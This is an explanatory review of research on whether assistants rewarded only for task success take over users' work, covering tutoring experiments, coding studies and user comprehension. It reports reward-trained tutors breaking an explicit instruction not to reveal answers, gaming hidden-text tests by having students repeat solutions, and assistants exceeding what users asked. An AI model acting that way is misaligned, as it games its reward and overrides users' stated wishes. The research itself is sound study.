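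OpenAI's *Model Spec* requires a "scope of autonomy", agreed in advance, that the user and the assistant both understand. It covers which sub-goals the assistant may pursue, what side effects are acceptable, and when the assistant must stop and ask. In one example, a user asks the assistant to book everything for a business trip to London. Before it starts, the assistant reads back the dates, the hotel area and a $4,000 budget, and asks for confirmation. The assistant must stay within the agreed scope even when going further seems to be in the user's interest. The main changes in the August 2026 update, listed in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), don't concern this rule.

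Under both companies' rules, whether the assistant should do everything depends on what the user wants or has agreed to. A success score doesn't reflect this. Suppose one user writes, "Please write this function for me", and another writes, "Please don't write this for me, I have an exam on Friday". If the assistant writes the same correct function for both, it does delegated work in the first conversation and takes over in the second, but both earn 1 because the check only runs the code.

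Models are usually also trained to follow instructions, and the penalty for drifting from a fixed copy of the model helps preserve the effects of that training. A student who asks for hints before an exam may therefore still get them. Users who don't say what they want are at greater risk of the assistant taking over, because it has to guess or ask.

Rewarding only success discourages the assistant from asking users whether they want to do some of the work. Using the invented numbers from the table, suppose the assistant asks, "Would you like to write part of this yourself?" Half of the users say yes, and the assistant respects their answer. Its average success is then 0.925, compared with 0.95 if it never asks and always works alone. A question about hyphens can raise the score by helping the code pass, but this question lowers the expected score, even though its answer determines whether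 working alone is delegation or takeover.

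## Have assistants trained on success been seen to take over?

The clearest cases come from AI tutors. When researchers rewarded a maths tutor for its student's correct answers, with no penalty for bad teaching, the tutor gave away the solution in nine out of ten conversations. The evidence for coding and writing assistants is only indirect, because nobody appears to have published the equivalent experiment.

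### Why tutors are the easiest case to test

A transcript often doesn't show what the user wanted or needed to do themselves. Maths tutoring is an exception, because the exercise is meant as practice and the student needs to work out the solution. A tutor that states the solution has therefore taken over, even if the student is pleased. This is called solution handover or leakage, and an LLM judge can look for it in the transcript.

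Tutoring is also where a success reward should favour takeover most strongly, because a maths problem contains all the information needed to solve it and the tutor has little to gain from the student's help. Takeover by tutors trained on success would therefore support the previous section's argument only in the case where it was most likely to hold. The argument would be much weaker if these tutors did not take over.

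### A tutor rewarded for correct answers

Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025), in *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to tutor a simulated student. The student was another small model, Llama-3.1-8B, which solved about a quarter of the problems by itself. The tutor could solve about two thirds. For each of the training problems, the two models held eight conversations of up to 16 turns. After each conversation, the student tried the same problem eight times, with everything the tutor had written still in view. The success score is the share of correct attempts:

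r_sol = (number of correct attempts) / 8

The full reward subtracts a penalty for bad teaching:

r = r_sol − λ × (1 − r_ped)

Here r_ped is 1 if all the LLM judges accept the tutor's teaching and 0 if any rejects it. One set of judgments covers whether the tutor hands over the solution, including by working through key steps without involving the student. The other covers style, such as whether the tutor writes too much or dominates the conversation. Suppose the student gets six of eight attempts right but a judge rejects the conversation. With λ = 0.5, the reward is 0.75 − 0.5 = 0.25. With λ = 0, it is 0.75, the same as if every judge had accepted the conversation.

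The researchers trained a separate tutor for each value of λ and tested them all on 500 new problems. A judge from a different model family decided whether each tutor had given away the solution.

| Tutor | Rise in student's solve rate (percentage points) | Conversations with handover |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 11.3 | 29.3% |
| λ = 0 | 36.2 | 89.5% |
| λ = 0.5 | 30.9 | 25.1% |
| λ = 0.75 | 25.3 | 10.6% |
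| λ = 1.0 | 24.7 | 18.4% |
| λ = 1.25 | 29.1 | 15.1% |
| λ = 1.5 | 21.2 | 5.4% |

With no penalty, training tripled both the student's improvement and the rate of handover. The tutor's system prompt told it never to reveal the answer, so rewarding success taught it to break an explicit instruction. In one conversation, the tutor greets the student, suggests breaking the problem down together, and then works through every case and gives the final answer, all in the same message. After conversations with this tutor, the student solved roughly 60% of the problems. The tutor itself solved two thirds, so this is about what one would expect if the student mostly copied its answers.

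The reward included small extra terms, mainly for correct formatting. One of them added 0.1 for ending the conversation before the turn limit. Telling the student the answer is a quick way to finish, so this bonus may have encouraged the assistant to hand over answers, especially when the student would have done equally well without being told. But the bonus is small compared with the success score, which can add a full point.

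A model that rates teaching, not used in the training, also scored the λ = 0 tutor's conversations much lower than the untrained tutor's (−2.8 against −0.2). But the λ = 0 tutor did slightly better than the untrained one on MathTutorBench, which compares single replies with those of human teachers, so a developer who tested only single replies would have missed the problem.

*ClinTutor-R1* (2025) describes the same shortcut in medical teaching. In early experiments, when the reward emphasised whether a group of students eventually reached the correct diagnosis, the tutor learned to reveal it too soon. When friendliness was rewarded, the tutor sometimes softened or avoided corrections after a student suggested something dangerous.

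### How large does the penalty need to be?

Raising λ from 0 to 0.5 made the most difference. It reduced the student's improvement by about 5 points and removed nearly three quarters of the handovers. Compared with the untrained tutor, the λ = 0.5 tutor helped its student much more and gave away slightly fewer solutions. Above 0.5 the curve is uneven. The tutor with λ = 1.25 did better than the one with λ = 1.0 on both measures, so some of the differences between neighbouring settings are probably due to chance.

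The formula shows why even a moderate penalty works. If a judge reliably notices handover, telling the student the answer increases the assistant's reward only when it raises the student's chance of success by more than the penalty, λ. For example, suppose the student succeeds 50% of the time after good hints and 90% of the time after being told. Telling adds 0.4 to the expected reward before the penalty, so the assistant does better by giving hints whenever the penalty is above 0.4.

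Since the success score can't exceed 1, any λ above 1 gives every rejected conversation a lower reward than every accepted one. The tutors trained with λ = 1.25 and λ = 1.5 still gave away some solutions, perhaps because the judge used in training missed some of them or the judge used in testing was stricter. GRPO may also have contributed. If judges reject all eight conversations about a problem, the penalty lowers all eight rewards equally and cancels out when GRPO subtracts the mean. Which of the eight GRPO reinforces then depends on the success score, which may well be highest where the tutor told the student most.

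A tutor that rarely gives away the solution doesn't necessarily teach well. One trained only on the judges' verdicts, not on the success score, gave away the solution in 3.4% of conversations, but its student improved by only 7.6 points, less than with the untrained tutor. A tutor can also achieve high success without constantly giving away the solution. DeepSeek V3, a much larger model that the researchers did not train, raised the student's solve rate by 39.3 points while giving away the solution in 46.6% of conversations. The λ = 0 tutor produced a smaller improvement and gave away the solution about twice as often.

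The penalty also doesn't require the tutor to be right. In one problem, someone presses the square-root key instead of the square key and gets 9. The original number must have been 81, so the intended answer was 81², or 6,561. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues present the λ = 0.75 tutor's conversation about this problem as an example of good guidance, but the tutor leads the student to 81, says that this is the correct answer, and then says that it isn't giving the answer away.

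### Testing the student on a new problem

A natural remedy is to test the student on a different problem. Macina, Kapur and Sachan (2026) tried this in *The Assistance Dilemma* with a training method called EDUARDO. Macina and Sachan had also worked on the earlier experiment, which used the same simulated student, Llama-3.1-8B.

The student and tutor discuss a problem, such as finding the sum of the prime factors of 85,085. A program then replaces everything the tutor wrote with the word "(hidden)" and leaves the student's own messages in place. With only these notes, the student makes 16 attempts at a variant of the problem, such as the same question about 34,034. The researchers had already measured how often the student solves the variant without any tutoring. If tutoring helps, the learning gain is the share of the possible improvement that the student achieved:

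Δ = (p_post − p_pre) / (1 − p_pre)

If the student succeeded in 3 of 16 attempts without tutoring and 8 of 16 after it, the gain Δ is (0.50 − 0.19) / (1 − 0.19), or about 0.38. If the student gets worse, Δ is p_post − p_pre.

Two reward gates, conditions that a conversation must meet before the gain counts, complete the design. An LLM judge votes three times on each, and the majority decides. The first gate requires the tutor's statements to be correct and doesn't let it leave the student's mistakes standing. The second forbids handover. The reward is:

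- Δ × γ, if the conversation passes both gates and the student improved
- Δ, if it passes both gates and the student didn't improve
- −0.2, if it fails either gate

The factor γ is at most 1 and falls when the tutor writes or thinks at excessive length.

A tutor fails the handover gate just by naming the key method before the student has tried anything, or by asking a question that contains the key step, such as "what do you get when you factor out x?"

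Stating the old answer should no longer help, because the tutor's words are hidden and the test uses a new problem. To find out which parts of the design mattered, the researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model with the full method, then three more times with one part missing. An outside judge rated the teaching from 1 to 5.

| Training | Gain on new problem | Conversations with handover | Teaching rating |
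|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.25 | 31% | 3.66 |
| Without the gates | 0.23 | 61% | 2.80 |
| Tested on the original problem | 0.23 | 47% | 2.72 |
| Tutor's words left visible | 0.24 | 13% | 3.18 |

The 13% in the last row is unreliable because 27% of that tutor's messages reached the student empty, so they couldn't reveal anything. The tutor had often used up its text allowance while thinking.

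Without the gates, the tutor handed over the solution about twice as often, but its student learned almost as much by the researchers' measure. Macina and colleagues conclude that "a behavior that costs nothing is not unlearned". This is the case from the previous section where the user's participation doesn't affect the score, so training doesn't discourage the tutor from giving the solution away.

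Telling the student the solution carries no penalty even when the student can't see what the tutor said. One explanation is that the student's own messages are kept, so a student who repeats the tutor's solution has a copy of it. During development, the researchers saw tutors exploit this by stating the answer and then asking the student to repeat it. Another explanation is that the student learns a good deal from its own attempts. In the same test, two tutors that gave away the solution in 83% and 93% of conversations still produced gains of 0.13 and 0.14.

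Compared with the earlier experiment, this one is weaker evidence that training on success creates the habit of taking over. The model's handover rate before training was 17%, but 70% of its messages were empty, so the 17% is too low to serve as a baseline. The 61% could reflect an old habit that training failed to remove. The difference between 61% and 31% also comes from one training run for each version, with one random seed and one model size. The confidence intervals, 56.5–65.0% and 26.7–34.6%, are far apart, but they cover only the uncertainty from the choice of test problems, and another run might produce a different gap.

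The gates didn't always reduce handover either. A 27-billion-parameter tutor gave away the solution in 9% of conversations both before and after training with the full method, while a 14-billion-parameter model's rate fell from 98% to 32%.

### Why the same model scores 29% and 93%

Macina and colleagues also tested the earlier group's tutor, which gave away the solution in 83% of conversations. That is far above the rates in the first table, but the rate for the untrained Qwen2.5-7B was also much higher, at 93% compared with 29.3% in the earlier test. The two tests used different judges, instructions and length limits, and the newer one probably also counted more kinds of hint as giving away the solution.

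So the 89.5% from the first experiment and the 61% from the second can't be compared, and neither is a natural rate of takeover. Comparisons within a single test are more informative. In the newer test, the earlier training had lowered handover only from 93% to 83%. The trained tutor's student also gained no more on new problems than the untrained tutor's (0.13 and 0.14), although it did slightly better on the original ones. The large improvement in the first experiment therefore seems to have depended mostly on testing the student on the same problem with the tutor's words in view.

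A handover rate of zero may not be the right target. In the real tutoring sessions that the researchers used for comparison, human tutors told students answers or solved problems jointly with them in about 29% of their moves. Some of this may be poor teaching, but a student who is completely stuck sometimes needs to be told something.

### The tutor that never steps back

Macina and colleagues also measured how training changed the 27-billion-parameter tutor's moves. They used 100 situations from real tutoring sessions, with a different simulated student, and had a judge classify each move. Guiding questions rose from 23.2% of moves to 41.4%, and requests for the student to justify an answer from 9.0% to 21.8%. Explanations fell from 18.5% to 3.9%, and supplied answers from 15.5% to 2.2%.

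In one situation, a student has to decide which of two sequences is arithmetic. The untrained model explains that Katie's sequence keeps adding 2 while Tom's keeps multiplying by 2, and tells the student to check option B. The student replies "Okay." The trained tutor asks for the key difference between the sequences, and the student explains it.

But during training, the share of moves in which the tutor asked the student to work independently fell to 0%. Good teachers gradually withdraw their help so that students can manage alone, and the benefit appears over many problems. In EDUARDO, the conversation covers one problem and the test follows immediately. Suppose that leaving the student to work alone lowers the gain on the next problem by 0.02 but raises it by 0.1 on each of the ten after that. The reward includes the loss but none of the later benefit, so training discourages the tutor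 from leaving the student to work alone.

This explanation is plausible, but the researchers didn't test it by training over a longer series of problems. If it is right, gates against handover don't prevent a milder form of takeover, in which the student does the reasoning but the tutor always decides what to do next.

### Paying the tutor for restraint

A trainer can also reward an assistant for holding back. *PEARL* (Chang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained a tutor on eight qualities, including accuracy, completeness, emotional support and not giving away the answer. An outside judge's score for not giving away the answer rose from 41.1 to 76.5 out of 100, and conversations grew from 5.3 rounds to 6.9. In blind comparisons, experienced teachers preferred the trained tutor 64% of the time and the original model 31% of the time.

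None of the PEARL tutors was trained on success alone, so the experiment doesn't test whether success causes handover. But it does show that the way a trainer combines the scores affects handover. When the researchers averaged the eight scores, reinforcement learning raised the tutor's overall rating from 81.5 to 88.6, but its score for avoiding handover fell from 75.9 to 74.1. When they standardised each quality's scores separately before averaging, so that no quality could dominate, the handover score rose to 84.7.

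PEARL also tested a penalty for long conversations. The previous section's example showed how penalizing an assistant for taking up the user's time can encourage takeover when the reward leaves out what the user learns. In PEARL, the penalty cut conversations from 15.0 rounds to 6.9, and the score for avoiding handover improved from 84.7 to 89.3. The reward already covered handover, so the tutor couldn't gain by giving away answers to save time. However, the score for guiding the student with questions fell from 93.3 to 88.6. These ratings came from the same model that provided the training reward, so they may be too high.

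### Indirect evidence from coding and writing

A direct test outside tutoring would need a user who can do some of the work. Trainers could reward an assistant only for code that passes its tests, then compare how often, before and after training, it writes the parts that users had asked to write themselves. ColBench can't provide this comparison because its simulated user never writes code. *SWE-Touch* (2026) comes closer because its simulated users edit the code while the assistant works, but this coding benchmark tests existing assistants and leaves training for such collaboration to future work.

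Existing assistants often step in too soon. In *AI Assistants Overassist*, Teo, Jain and colleagues (2026) had four models read a simulated student's reasoning on 1,500 coding, maths and brain-teaser problems. The models read 50 characters at a time and could interrupt once. They interrupted in 90% of cases, on average after less than a fifth of the reasoning. When the student would have found the right answer alone, GPT-5.2 still interrupted 98% of the time.

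Scoring the assistant on the student's answer would reward most of this behavior. About 25% of interruptions turned a wrong answer into a right one, while 5% did the reverse. But the interruptions didn't reliably help the student with related problems. In a smaller comparison on brain teasers, 50 people playing the teacher interrupted less often and later than the models, and they were more likely to give a hint than a complete solution.

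The models may have interrupted partly because they couldn't tell how the student would do. When Teo and colleagues showed them the whole attempt and whether it was correct, the models stepped in on fewer than 3% of the problems the student had solved. Without this information, telling the models to intervene only when truly necessary made little difference. The study can't isolate the effect of a success reward, because companies train such models on many things at once, including people's preferences for complete answers.

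That preference for completeness may be enough to cause a similar problem. *Boundary Suppression Asymmetry in Post-trained Assistants* (2026) examines assistants trained not to answer too little. It finds that they are harder to hold to a narrow request, because they include more material and keep going after giving a sufficient answer. The paper suggests that this training may strengthen a tendency that was already there. A reward for completeness isn't a reward for success, but both can favour an assistant that does more than the user asked for.

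Two studies of programmers are relevant to takeover, but they don't test a success reward either. *(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026) compared students who used an agent that edits code with students who used a chatbot that offers only short, generic snippets. Both tools ran on GPT-4.1, so they differed in what they were allowed to do, not in what a reward had taught them. Ellis and colleagues trained a coding assistant to complete predictable code and stop where the programmer has a real choice to make. The 18 participants in their study preferred it to another assistant 78% of the time, and it made 38% fewer suggestions. This suggests that programmers can like an assistant that does less, but the study included no assistant trained only on success.

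Sun and colleagues trained an assistant on success alone in a software task, but their simulated user only answered questions, leaving no programming for the assistant to take over.

### What if the user wants a product?

Someone who wants a finished product is usually asking the assistant to hand over the solution. Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026) studied such a case in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*. They took detailed descriptions of images, hid some of the details, and trained an assistant to uncover them by questioning a simulated user. The reward was the share of hidden details that appeared in the assistant's final description, which is close to a pure success score.

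In a study with 76 people, an assistant rewarded for success helped participants match a reference image significantly better than the untrained one did, while asking fewer questions and taking less of their time. The participants delegated all of the drawing, which they had no reason to want to do themselves. They still determined what the image should contain, because the assistant couldn't earn its reward in training without asking questions.

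Unlike the maths student, the person who wants an image has information that raises the score. Handover rates from tutoring therefore can't predict how often a coding or writing assistant would take over, especially before it has found out what the user wants. These rates also measure only who did the work. None of the tutoring experiments measured whether the assistant took decisions away from the user, as it would by silently dropping a supplier from a comparison.

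The λ = 0 tutor's disregard for its instructions is more likely to carry over. If some users in training ask to write part of the code themselves and this lowers the pass rate, a reward based only on tests will favour an assistant that ignores their requests. The incentive could be more direct than in tutoring, because a coding assistant can submit the function itself, whereas the tutor's reward depended on what the student wrote afterwards. Whether the assistant would learn to ignore such users depends on how often they appear in training and how strongly the rest of its training teaches it to follow instructions.

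In the survey for *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (2026), roughly a third of the respondents who used coding agents preferred to collaborate even on a simple, low-risk task they could have delegated. Some wanted to be sure they understood the code, some to learn, and others to keep the work aimed at their goal. Like the maths student, the first two groups can lose what they wanted from the work if the assistant gives them a correct function too early.

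## Do users understand work that passes the check?

A transcript can show who did the work, but it rarely shows whether the user understands the result. Someone who typed half of a function may have forgotten how it works a week later, while someone who delegated all of it may have read every line. To measure comprehension, researchers take the assistant away and set tasks like these:

| Task | Word-count function | Supplier comparison |
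|---|---|---|
| Explain it | Say why "The" and "the" count as one word | Say why one supplier comes first |
| Predict its behaviour | Say what it returns for an empty text | Say who would come first if delivery costs doubled |
| Find a fault | Notice that it skips the last word | Notice that one price leaves out tax |
| Change it | Make it ignore numbers | Add a fourth supplier |

Researchers can also ask people how well they think they understand a program. *A Systematic Literature Review of the Use of GenAI Assistants* (Qiao, Shihab and Hundhausen, 2025) lists these self-ratings among four common ways to measure understanding. The other three are asking factual questions about the program, asking for opinions such as a better name for a function, and having people edit the code.

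Understanding one piece of work is different from learning a skill for later tasks. An experienced programmer has the skill to understand the word-count function but won't understand it until they read it. A beginner might be able to explain every line after a walkthrough and still be unable to write the next function alone. Maths tutoring aims only at the skill, since nobody has to maintain the exercise afterwards.

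### Two functions that pass the same tests

The most direct evidence comes from *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, 2026). In the study, 35 students, academics and professional developers wrote one short Java function by hand, wrote another with a chat assistant, and only read the description of a third. The functions did simple jobs, such as calculating an invoice, and participants had to revise their code until it passed the researchers' tests.

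The researchers then planted faults in all three functions, for example by changing a plus to a minus, and asked the participants to find them without any help. The participants hadn't known this was coming.

| Code | Average time to write it | Planted faults found | Average time spent looking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by hand | 24 min 41 s | 88.5% | 2 min 3 s |
| Written with the assistant | 14 min 31 s | 80.0% | 2 min 33 s |
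| Never seen before | – | 66.9% | 4 min 8 s |

A success reward would give the first two rows the same score. The difference in understanding between them is modest, and on the study's main measure, time per fault found, it was only just significant (p = 0.043). Participants did far better with code they had produced with the assistant than with unseen code, so prompting an assistant and checking its output does build some understanding.

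The study may overstate how much writing code by hand helps people catch real mistakes. Participants said they found 59% of the faults in their handwritten code because they remembered the original, compared with 34% for the assisted code. Remembering the original helps people spot a fault that someone adds later, but not a mistake that was there from the start, because the code would still match what they remember.

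Participants didn't use the time they saved to test the assistant's code more thoroughly. Screen recordings showed about the same amount of checking for both functions. Ten people said they had only skimmed the generated code, and one of them explained, "That's a problem for my future self."

### Recognising one's own website

Balepur and colleagues randomly assigned 54 computer science students to build a web page for a variant of tic-tac-toe with either their code-editing agent or their snippets-only chatbot. The students then answered questions about their own code while seeing only the excerpts included in the questions.

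| Question | Agent users correct | Chatbot users correct |
|---|---|---|
| Which of these names appear in your code? | 70% | 79% |
| Which of these two equivalent snippets is yours? | 59% | 96% |
| What is this piece of code for? | 63% | 86% |
| What would happen if this part changed? | 74% | 75% |

Agent users did only slightly better than chance at recognising their own code. But the first two questions mainly test memory, which matters less than being able to work out what the code does. The last two are closer to testing comprehension. On those, agent users were worse at explaining what their code was for and about as good at predicting the effect of a change. The researchers suggest that the prediction questions may have been too easy, or that people can understand how a website behaves without understanding its code.

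All the students then had to extend their own page with help only from the chatbot, adding a reset button, coloured symbols and a new way to win. Agent users started with pages that met more of the original requirements, but they did not do significantly better on the extension. Two effects may have cancelled out. In a statistical model with scores from 0 to 1, starting with a better page raised agent users' extension scores by about 0.18, while understanding the page less lowered them by about 0.20. This explanation is less certain than the comparison between the groups, because the researchers didn't vary comprehension separately.

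How well a student's first page met the requirements did little to predict how well the student understood it. Students' scores on a web programming quiz and the tool they had used explained about 40% of the variation in comprehension. Adding the score for the finished page raised this to only 42%. Among students who used the agent, those who knew little about web programming submitted pages as good as those of students who knew a lot, but understood them less well.

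Asking users which assistant they like wouldn't correct for this. Agent users reported understanding their code less well than chatbot users did, but they still preferred the agent.

### Learning a new library

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, studied learning instead. They recruited 52 software developers who had never used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. More than half had at least seven years of coding experience. Everyone had up to 35 minutes for two tasks, such as writing a timer that prints each second while other functions run. A randomly chosen half could use an assistant based on GPT-4o that could write complete, correct solutions. Afterwards, everyone took a quiz on Trio without AI. They had known about the quiz, but had been told to finish the tasks as fast as possible.

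The developers with AI averaged about 50% on the quiz, and those without it averaged about 65%. Anthropic, where Tamkin works, gives the second figure as 67% in its summary of the study, but 65% better fits the paper's reported gap of 4.15 points on a 27-point quiz, or about 15 percentage points. The gap is about three quarters of a standard deviation (d = 0.738, p = 0.01), which is fairly large for under an hour's work.

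AI saved little time in return. The group with AI finished in about 23 minutes on average and the group without it in about 25, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.39). Some people spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant. AI did help people finish, though. Everyone who had it completed the second task, while 4 of the 26 without it ran out of time.

The gap was largest on questions about debugging and smallest on questions about reading code. Shen and Tamkin hadn't planned this breakdown, so it is weaker evidence than the overall result. A plausible reason for it is that developers without AI had to work out how to fix more errors. The typical developer without AI ran into three during the tasks, compared with one for the typical developer with AI.

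Shen and Tamkin also watched the screen recordings and sorted most of the AI users into six patterns.

| How they used the assistant | People | Quiz score | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% | 24 min |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 min |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 min |
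| Had it write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 min |
| Began with a few questions, then had it write everything | 4 | 35% | 22 min |
| Had it debug or check their code again and again | 4 | 24% | 31 min |

The 86% comes from two people, so it is weak evidence that people should let AI write the code and then ask about it. The developers also chose their own way of working, and those who asked follow-up questions may have been more curious or better programmers to begin with. Anthropic's summary says that the patterns don't show cause and effect. To test for that, researchers would have to assign people to the patterns at random.

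Slowing people down doesn't seem to be enough to make them understand the code. Nine developers pasted in the assistant's code, and another nine typed it out by hand. Those who typed took about as long as the people without AI, but scored no better on the quiz than those who pasted.

### Changing a program that someone else wrote

Most of the code in a program with thousands of lines is unfamiliar to the user, with or without AI. *Faster but Not Wiser* (Qiao, Shihab et al., 2025) tested 15 graduate students on a sports web application of about 3,800 lines. Each student had 30 minutes to add one feature without AI and then 30 minutes to add a similar one with GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant. After each feature, they answered questions about how the program worked.

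| Measure | Without Copilot | With Copilot |
|---|---|---|
| Time for the first part of the feature | 21 min 22 s | 10 min 32 s |
| Tests passed, out of 13 | 4.2 | 7.2 |
| Comprehension score | 52% | 48% |

The differences in speed and correctness are statistically significant, but the small drop in comprehension is not (p = 0.59). With only 15 students, the study could easily have missed a moderate change in comprehension in either direction.

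The students all worked without Copilot first, which makes the comparison harder to interpret. By the second round, they knew the program better and knew that questions would follow, so one might have expected higher scores even if Copilot had no effect. But they may also have been tired, which could have lowered their scores.

One student passed all 13 tests with Copilot by pasting in the first solution it offered, then scored 5 out of 15 on comprehension.

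In the Copilot round, the students who understood the program best went back to look at the code an average of 10.8 times after writing some of it, compared with 2.3 times for the others. They also spent a third as much of their time reading Copilot's responses. Going back to the code may have helped them understand it, but students who already understood more may also have been more inclined to check.

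Oertel and colleagues cite another experiment, in which 21 developers showed no major difference in comprehension with and without AI. Perhaps AI lowers comprehension mainly when it writes code that users would otherwise have written themselves. When users change a large existing program, they can get by without understanding most of it, with or without AI.

### Reading code with an explanation beside it

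An assistant can also explain code that it didn't write. In *Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (White, Rose and colleagues, 2026), 20 students read six pieces of Java code of about 30 to 70 lines and could use Google's Gemini for three of them. They then answered four questions about each piece without AI, covering what it did, how it was organised, what it would output and how to modify it.

While they worked, a small motor on the arm or shoulder vibrated every few seconds, and the students pressed a button as soon as they felt it. People respond more slowly when their main task demands more attention. With AI, students took 11.2% longer to react overall, even though the researchers left out the periods when students were typing. They still took 6.9% longer during the questions, when they no longer had the AI. The students' own ratings of their workload didn't differ significantly.

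The extra effort did not measurably improve comprehension. Scores averaged 3.22 out of 4 with AI and 3.23 without it. But the questions were too easy to reveal much, since students got all four right about half the time and could still see the code while answering. A harder test might have shown that the explanations helped.

About a quarter of the students said they had mostly read the AI's explanation instead of the code. One felt they had missed important information as a result, while others used the explanation as an overview and checked it against the code.

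### Essays and other writing

There is less evidence about writing. Oertel and colleagues cite a study by Kosmyna and colleagues in which 54 people wrote essays, some of them using ChatGPT. The ChatGPT users remembered less of their essays and felt less ownership of them. They were also less engaged when they later wrote without it, although only 18 people took part in that last session. Writers who forget the wording of an essay may still be able to defend its argument, just as programmers who don't recognise a snippet of their code may still be able to explain it. Asking writers to answer objections to their essay or revise it for another audience would test their understanding more directly.

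Shen and Tamkin cite research on writing skill by Wu and colleagues, who are not the group that developed COLLABLLM. People produced better work when they used AI for tasks such as writing performance reviews and welcome emails, but the improvement didn't carry over to later tasks they did alone. This suggests they didn't learn the skill from the AI's drafts, but it doesn't suggest that they failed to understand the emails they sent.

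### Did rewarding success cause the gap?

None of these studies shows that a success reward makes users understand less, because they all tested existing models and products. To isolate the reward's effect, researchers would have to train two assistants that differ only in whether the reward includes user comprehension, and then test how well each assistant's users understand the work.

Delegation alone may explain much of the gap. A developer who gets a finished function from a colleague might understand it just as poorly, and Shen and Tamkin point out that their study had no group that got help from a person.

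Users' expectations probably also affect how much they learn. Oertel and colleagues describe memory experiments by Grinschgl and colleagues in which people who could offload some of what they had to remember did better on a task but worse on a surprise memory test. When people knew about the test in advance but had to offload anyway, almost all of the harm disappeared. Most participants in the Java and website experiments had no reason to study their code, so people who expect to maintain a program might learn more from the same assistant. But the developers learning Trio knew about their quiz, so expecting a test isn't always enough.

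In Balepur and colleagues' experiments, a reward based only on the success of the first web page would have favoured the agent over the other tool, even though the agent's users understood their pages less well.

### When is it worth understanding the result?

Understanding matters most when the check misses an error. A user who can follow the supplier comparison may notice that one price leaves out tax, even if the judge gave the table full marks.

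Users' understanding also matters when the finished work has to change. When programmers maintain or further develop software, they spend an estimated 52% to 70% of that time understanding the code, according to the studies that Qiao, Shihab and Hundhausen review. A user who already understands a program can skip some of that work.

Finally, some users have to answer for the result. A student may have to explain an essay to an examiner, and a manager may have to justify the choice of supplier. The assistant can draft an explanation, but the user still has to judge whether it is true. Oertel and colleagues cite a focus group in which software architects saw accepting responsibility for systems they didn't fully understand as a risk to their organisations.

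For many artifacts, not only throwaway scripts, there are strong reasons not to worry about whether users understand them. If a program needs work later, the assistant can often do it. The experiments tested people without the assistant, or at least without its ability to write the code, but most users will still have it when something breaks. AI can also give people a working program they would not otherwise have. In Anderson, Vaz Pereira and colleagues' *ChatGPT: Friend or Foe* (2026), three of five advanced students managed to change an unfamiliar program with ChatGPT, compared with one of five without it.

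On average, the assistant in Oertel and colleagues' study saved about 10 minutes of programming, and searching the resulting code for faults took 30 seconds longer. At that rate, the user would have to search the code about 20 times to use up the time saved. But this leaves out the faults that people missed. Each function contained four faults, and people missed about one more for every three functions when they had produced the code with the assistant. That hardly matters in a script that renames holiday photos, but one missed fault in a payroll program could waste far more time than the assistant saved.

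Relying on the assistant for maintenance also works only while it can solve the problem. Six of Oertel and colleagues' participants described getting stuck in a loop where they pasted in error messages and received new code that also failed. They ended up without a working program or a better idea of what was wrong. Stronger models should get stuck less often, but when they do get stuck, the problem is likely to be harder and the user may have less experience with the code.

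A trainer can't easily tell from the task whether a user needs to understand the result. Balepur and colleagues suggest that finishing quickly may be enough for personal projects done for fun. But seven of Oertel and colleagues' participants said they avoid AI for hobby projects, or when learning something new, because they want to stay in control of the code or understand the ideas behind it. Eleven were happy to hand over work that was simple, less critical or easy to check, and some of them accepted that they would understand it less well.

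## How could participation and understanding enter the reward?

A trainer who wants users to take part in the work, or to understand it, has to express that goal as a number in the reward. The reward could add points for participation or understanding, or make either one a condition for earning anything. It could also depend on how well the user does on a test without the assistant, how much the user gains over working alone, or how much the user's own actions influence later events. Training raises whatever number the trainer computes, so each design can also reward an assistant that scores well without helping the user as intended.

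### Points for taking part

The simplest design adds a term to the success score:

R = success + w × participation

Participation is easy to measure, for example by the share of the code that the user typed. But an assistant could raise that share by giving the user code to retype. In Shen and Tamkin's experiment, developers who retyped the assistant's code scored no better on the quiz than those who pasted it, so the share can rise while understanding stays the same.

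An LLM judge could instead estimate from the conversation how well the user understands the work. But the judge would have trouble telling whether a user who writes "Makes sense, thanks" actually understands, and an assistant can prompt that reply by asking "Does that make sense?" after every step.

Models can learn from a score of the interaction. *MindCopilot* (2026) trained a small model to continue a writer's text, with such a score as the only reward. The score rose substantially, especially when the model could use the history of earlier interactions. But a higher score doesn't necessarily mean that writers understand their texts better.

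### No reward unless the user understands

A reward gate makes understanding a condition:

R = success if the user passes a comprehension check, and −p otherwise

If all eight conversations in a GRPO group leave the user equally confused, a weighted term like the maths tutor's penalty changes every reward by the same amount, so success alone decides which conversations GRPO reinforces. A gate gives all eight the same reward, so GRPO reinforces none. But an assistant that never gets a user through the gate has no successful example to learn from.

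Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues tried both designs with their maths tutor. With the gate and a penalty of 1, the tutor gave away solutions less often, in 5.3% of conversations, but the student improved by only 12.6 percentage points. With a weighted penalty of 1.5, the tutor gave away solutions at almost the same rate and the student improved by 21.2 points. When the tutors could plan privately before replying, the gate did slightly better, so the experiment doesn't show which design is better.

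The easiest way for an assistant to satisfy a gate is to get users just past the threshold. If users need three correct answers out of four, the assistant gains nothing by explaining the fourth. The check also has to cover the right things. *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (2026), a study of software practitioners, recommends using code review as a "comprehension gate" at work. It adds that reviewers detect lost understanding only if they examine the reasoning and assumptions behind the code as well as its behaviour.

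### Testing the user without the assistant

A trainer can also quiz users when they don't have access to the assistant, or have them change the finished work. A computer can run tests on a function the user has changed, so this second measure of comprehension is as repeatable as the original success score.

Macina and colleagues trained their maths tutors with such a test. They suggest that rewarding what users can do on their own may also work in any other field where an agent should build the user's abilities.

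An assistant could easily raise the test score by coaching the user on the likely questions. Choosing the questions at random after the conversation makes that harder. The assistant could also raise the score by delivering a simpler function, which is easier to explain. The simpler function might be better, or it might lack a feature the user wanted, so the reward still has to include the success score. If users can look at the code during the test, the assistant also has a reason to write clear comments, which would help users later too.

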